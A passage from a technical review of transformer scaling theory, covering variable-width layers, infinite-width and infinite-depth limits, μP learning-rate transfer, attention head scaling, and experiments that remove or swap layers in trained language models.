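In all these sweeps, every layer has the same width. Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) varied the width across layers in *Variable-Width Transformers* and gained about as much as one would by replacing a mediocre aspect ratio with the best one. Their networks are wide in the first and last layers and narrow in between. The narrowest layer is three quarters of the way through and has 30% of the standard width.

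The residual vector keeps its full length throughout. A narrow layer reads and changes only some of the coordinates, and the others bypass it until a wider layer reads them again. At 500 million parameters, this shape did better than networks that widened steadily, narrowed steadily or were widest in the middle. Wu and colleagues had expected networks that were widest in the middle to do best, because researchers often associate the middle layers with meaning.

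| Parameters | Constant width | Variable width |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 3.452 | 3.430 |
| 500 million | 3.138 | 3.099 |
| 1 billion | 2.926 | 2.890 |
| 2 billion | 2.751 | 2.726 |

The numbers are training losses on text that the networks saw only once. All four constant-width networks had a ratio N/L of 40, so they were not badly shaped. Wu and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that the variable-width design reaches the 2-billion-parameter baseline's loss with 22% less compute. It also uses less memory when generating text, because its average width is about 11% smaller. A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so making the widths unequal lowers the average width at a fixed parameter count.

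The gain may come more from the longer residual vector than from the narrow middle layers. The paper's width formula makes the outer layers about twice as wide as the baseline's, and the residual vector is as long as the widest layer. When Wu and colleagues discarded the bypassed coordinates at 500 million parameters and filled the gaps with zeros, the loss was 3.124, so nearly two thirds of the improvement disappeared. Zhou and Bordelon's fixed-ρ networks also combine a long residual vector with small blocks. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea inside each layer. It replaces the usual feedforward block, which widens the vector and then narrows it, with blocks that narrow it first, and trades that inner width against N and L at a fixed budget.

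These designs are harder to run efficiently because current software and hardware are built for identical layers, and Wu and colleagues don't recommend adopting theirs immediately. They used μP for width, reported no rule for depth, and trained all sizes with the same learning rate. No one has yet swept the aspect ratio and the width profile together, so the best ratio for a network with unequal layers is unknown.

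## Where real training departs from the assumptions

The theorems on joint limits assume that the training run stays fixed as the network grows, that training uses neither normalization nor Adam, and that the network has so many layers that each makes only a small change. Large language models depart from most of these assumptions, but some of the departures don't matter.

### Steps and examples

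The constants in the error bound of *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* quickly become enormous as training gets longer. A constant that grew like k^k after k steps, for instance, would reach 10^10 after 10 steps and 10^200 after 100. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass believe that a more careful proof would weaken the bound's dependence on the number of examples, which is only logarithmic in Chizat's theorem for fixed N.

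In practice, designers train larger networks on more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, with constant depth and batch size, doubling the width quadruples both the parameters and the training steps. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* points out that real runs are close to the opposite of the theoretical limit, because they take many more steps than the network has units of width.

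The infinite-width limit gets less accurate during training, but measured errors grow much more slowly than the proved constants. Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under μP and compared them with a network of width 4,096, which stood in for the infinite one. The gap in loss grew with training time t at least as fast as t^0.6, and the gap in the largest eigenvalue of the NTK grew roughly as t².

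### How wide is wide enough

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* compares networks of many widths throughout training under μP. The team looked at their losses, their outputs on individual test examples and their internal features. The width at which a network nearly matched the widest ones depended on the task:

| Task | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
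| CIFAR-5m, small images | One pass through 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet, photographs | Four passes, with altered copies of the images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles | One pass | About 4,000 |

Early in training, much narrower networks also matched the widest ones. The narrowest fell behind first, so the width needed to match the limit grows with training time. Wikitext-103 has about 100 million words, whereas large language models now train on more than ten trillion tokens. Even a width of 16,384 is probably too small to match the limit throughout such a run.

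Averaging the outputs of several networks with different random initializations removes the random part of the error. This helped narrow networks somewhat, but a single wide network still beat an ensemble of narrow ones. Most of the error was therefore systematic, which weakens estimates of the best shape that treat the effect of finite width as noise from initialization. A likely cause was that, in narrow networks, more of the target lay along kernel eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which networks learn slowly. The eigenvalues themselves hardly depended on width.

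Late in training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the gap between the loss and its infinite-width limit shrank as a power of the width. The exponents differed between the tasks and were far from 1, the value that small corrections to the mean-field limit would give. This is a reason to doubt that such corrections explain the width exponents near 1 that Liu and colleagues fitted to language models.

Repeating the data made the effect of width less regular. On a subset of 200,000 images, the differences in training loss between widths persisted even for the widest networks. When half of the labels in a smaller subset were wrong, some ensembles of narrow networks did better on test images than ensembles of wider ones.

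### Why the learning rate can transfer anyway

It is surprising that the same learning rate stays best for two networks even as their losses grow further apart. *Tensor Programs V* left this unexplained. Noci and colleagues propose an explanation based on *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. On a parabola with curvature λ, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/λ. When a neural network is trained at learning rate η, its sharpness often rises to about 2/η and then stays there.

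Under μP, the sharpness followed nearly the same curve at every width, after correction for how the learning rate scales. The gap in sharpness between narrower networks and the wide network did not grow over time, while the gap in loss did. Under the NTK scaling, wider networks had lower sharpness, and the best learning rate did not transfer across widths.

A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. If it has D inputs and one output, D² + D + 1 numbers describe its training completely, whatever its width N. The numbers that determine the curvature near the solution change at a speed that doesn't depend on N under μP but is proportional to 1/N under the NTK scaling. Width therefore affects training under μP only through the starting values, which differ from their infinite-width limits by about 1/√N.

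With α = 1/2 and one layer per block, the sharpness also agreed across depths and the best learning rate transferred. With two layers per block, and in vision transformers, the sharpness curves for different depths separated during training and the best learning rate did not transfer. The blocks of these networks become lazy at α = 1/2. The evidence linking sharpness to learning-rate transfer is correlational, and Noci and colleagues accept that other properties may influence the best rate. Late in training, the sharpness began to fall at a time that depended on width, and the best rate shifted slightly even under μP.

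Qiu and colleagues later found larger shifts with newer optimizers. Under μP, the best learning rate for some matrix-based optimizers kept drifting at realistic widths, especially when the optimizer rescaled each update to a set average size. Dividing the matrices into blocks, or fixing how far an update can stretch a vector, reduced the drift. The researchers then trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, increasing the data with model size. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW with μP, but under the standard parameterization this advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. The μP rules can therefore be useful even when the number of steps grows, a case their derivation does not cover.

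### More heads or longer keys

In many transformers, the residual width N equals the number of heads M times the key dimension n_k, the number of coordinates in each query and key. Doubling either M or n_k therefore doubles N. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) shows that the two choices lead to different infinite networks.

With μP's division by n_k, attention scores at initialization are typically about 1/√n_k in size, which is 0.125 for n_k = 64 and 0.03 for n_k = 1,024. As n_k grows, the initial scores in every head approach zero. What the heads learn depends on averages over n_k coordinates, which also become the same for every head. In the limit, all heads in a layer compute the same attention weights, so the layer acts like a single-head layer. In vision transformers with 16 heads, the variance of the attention scores across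 heads after 2,500 steps fell roughly as 1/n_k².

If n_k stays fixed as the number of heads grows, the heads remain different from one another. Each behaves like an independent draw from a distribution that training changes, while the network's output becomes deterministic. Large models such as Llama 3.1 mostly grow this way, which fits the theorem of Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, which treats n_k as a constant.

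Dividing the attention scores by √n_k, as standard transformers do, keeps the heads diverse as n_k grows. But the keys and queries become more aligned during training, which would make the scores explode unless their updates are made smaller. Even with smaller updates, Bordelon and colleagues find that the gradients diverge after two or more SGD steps as n_k goes to infinity. A stable limit requires dividing by n_k instead, even though that makes the heads identical.

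At finite sizes, dividing by √n_k worked better, even though that scaling has no stable limit. The test used small language models trained on web text for 10,000 Adam steps. The starting model had 8 heads, n_k = 8 and 4 layers, and one dimension was enlarged at a time. Adding heads helped about equally under both scalings, but increasing n_k helped much more with division by √n_k. Adding layers at α = 1 brought little or no improvement, perhaps because a residual width of only 64 was the bottleneck. The losses were still around 5, so the results are weak evidence about well-trained models.

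Depth also affects attention. If n_k and L both go to infinity at α = 1/2, the attention scores stay at zero throughout training, so each head takes an unweighted average over the sequence. At α = 1 the network can learn where to attend, but the untrained network transmits less information about its input, and deep networks learned more slowly early in training.

### How much of μP comes from the embedding layer

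μP assumes that weight updates align fully with the activations they multiply. Measurements cited in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* show low alignment early in training and incomplete alignment even late. The study asks why μP works well anyway.

The study compares μP with a version of the standard parameterization that divides the AdamW learning rate by N in every layer. The two then differ in only four settings: the learning rate of the embedding table (which turns tokens into vectors), the learning rate of the normalization gains, the initial variance of the output weights and the attention scaling. The study tests all 16 combinations in GPT-style transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048, mostly trained for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each.

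The embedding learning rate made the largest difference. μP keeps it constant because the network looks up one row of the table for each token rather than summing over N entries. The standard version cuts it 16-fold between widths 128 and 2,048. This cut made training unstable near the best learning rate, and the formula the study fitted to the losses was about three times less accurate than under μP. Keeping the embedding rate constant removed the instability and brought the standard version level with μP. Lowering the embedding rate caused the same instability in μP.

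The embedding learning rate mattered most early in training. Switching a μP network to the lower rate partway through a run raised the final loss by about 0.1 to 0.2, with larger increases after earlier switches. Changing the initial variance of the output weights had little effect, probably because learning rate warmup compensates for it.

This doesn't mean that the rest of μP is unnecessary, because the comparison had already given the hidden layers μP's 1/N rule, and the constant embedding rate is itself a prediction of the theory. Changing the attention scaling alone, in either parameterization, also made larger networks more sensitive to errors in the copied learning rate. This effect can't come from a growing key dimension, because n_k was 64 at every width, so the two attention scalings differed only by a constant factor of 8. All the networks had the same depth, and each configuration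 ran once.

At 20 tokens per parameter, most of the combinations reached nearly the same loss, so the choice mattered less. But stronger weight decay made the copied learning rate less reliable. The usual rule for scaling weight decay assumes a fixed number of steps, and the study found no fully satisfactory replacement.

### Normalization and the optimizer

The strongest results on joint limits cover neither the normalization nor the optimizers of ordinary language models:

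| Result | Network | Normalization | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, proof | Two-matrix blocks, N, M and L to infinity | None | Gradient descent with clipping |
| Zhang and Hayou, proof | Linear one-matrix blocks, N and L to infinity | None | Gradient descent with clipping |
| Bordelon and colleagues, derivation with methods from physics | Transformers, with limits in heads, key dimension and depth | Before each branch | SGD; only scaling arguments for Adam |
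| Qiu and colleagues, argument from Tensor Programs | Plain networks of fixed depth, N to infinity | None | Shampoo |

*Tensor Programs IVb* covers Adam at fixed depth, and Zhou and Bordelon derive a joint limit for Adam but do not fully prove it. The theorem in the first row also requires a nonlinearity with five bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth approximations of it.

The lack of proofs for Adam and normalization is probably less serious than the assumption of a fixed training time. Noci and colleagues found similar links between sharpness and learning-rate transfer in GPT-2 and vision transformers trained with Adam or AdamW. Normalization also prevents some of the explosions that the proofs have to rule out by other means. But it can hide the difference between branch exponents, so a theory that omits normalization may be wrong about which exponents work in a transformer.

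### Removing and swapping layers

The infinite-depth limits treat a network as a long series of small steps. Researchers can test this picture on trained models by removing layers or changing their order. Let a and b be the functions of two neighboring layers, each with a branch factor of 1/L. If a runs first, the result is

h + a(h)/L + b(h + a(h)/L)/L.

Removing one of two adjacent layers changes the output by order 1/L. Swapping them changes it only by order 1/L², because the swap matters only through the slight change each layer's output makes to the other's input. At α = 1/2, the two effects are of order 1/√L and 1/L. In a deep enough network, swapping adjacent layers should therefore do much less damage than removing one of them.

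Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed and swapped layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. In the middle of the network, swaps did less harm than removals, as the small-step picture predicts. The picture fails at the ends of the network, where removing or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in Pythia.

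Layers that each take a small step don't necessarily take similar steps. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared swapping two layers with copying one layer's weights over the other's, and measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities don't change. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping did less damage than copying for all 31 pairs of neighboring layers, but copying also did little damage, with a median divergence of about 0.014. Removing even the least important layer raised the loss by 0.09. Copying and removal were tested on different prompts, so they can only be compared roughly, but the results suggest that a neighboring layer can replace much of what a missing layer does.

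In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, removing layer 17 raised the loss by only 0.025, while copying between neighbors always gave a divergence of at least 0.10. So for some layers, removing them did less damage than replacing them with a copy of a neighbor, although Garcia counts the worse of the two copying directions, which somewhat exaggerates the damage from copying. In Pythia, the gap between copying and swapping grew during training, so the layers became more specialized even where their order mattered little.

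In shallow networks, each layer's step isn't small. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, bypassed single layers at different stages of training. In six runs of a 12-layer Pythia model, an interior layer's average change to the vector rose from 39% of the vector's size at step 14,000 to 59% at step 143,000. Across larger models from three families, some layers mattered much more than others, and the ranking of layers by importance was fairly stable. The median rank correlation was 0.91 between successive checkpoints and 0.68 between the first and the last. A continuous limit allows such differences if importance varies smoothly with position.

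Removing several layers at once shows how they depend on each other. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) divided four models with 28 to 40 layers into groups of two layers and tested every set of removals up to a given size, about 53,000 pruned models. In each model, removing any one of three to five critical groups, usually the earliest, more than doubled the perplexity (the exponential of the loss). Among the other groups, removing two close together raised the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra increase decayed over a distance of about 3 to 6 layers and was close to zero beyond 10.

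One explanation is that nearby layers move the vector in similar directions, so removing both doubles the error and quadruples its effect on the loss. Another is that each layer can partly compensate when the other is removed. The second seems more likely, because the changes made by consecutive layers in Pythia point in nearly unrelated directions. In a continuous limit, the number of layers over which they interact should grow in proportion to depth, but four models of similar depth aren't enough to test that.

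Su and colleagues also replaced each removed stretch with a linear map fitted to reproduce its output. With this repair, removing one contiguous block was best or nearly best, whereas spreading the removals out had been better without it. A linear map can therefore imitate some of what neighboring layers do together, but far from all of it. Even with the best choice of layers and the repair, removing 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers raised the perplexity from 13.7 to 35.1.

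The strongest support for treating depth as continuous comes from comparing models of different depths. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper, independently trained one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as they would if both models approximated the same path with different numbers of steps.

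They also skipped layers in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B while it worked on math problems. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers but still affected the prediction. The second half is thus consistent with layers making many nearly independent corrections, whereas layers in the first half build on each other's results. The models did not use more of their depth on harder problems.

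Evidence from perplexity can overstate how interchangeable layers are. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) finds that which layers seem safe to remove depends on the test, and that some layers with little effect on perplexity may be critical for reasoning. Csordás and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing half of a model's layers barely affected its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but made it worse at math.
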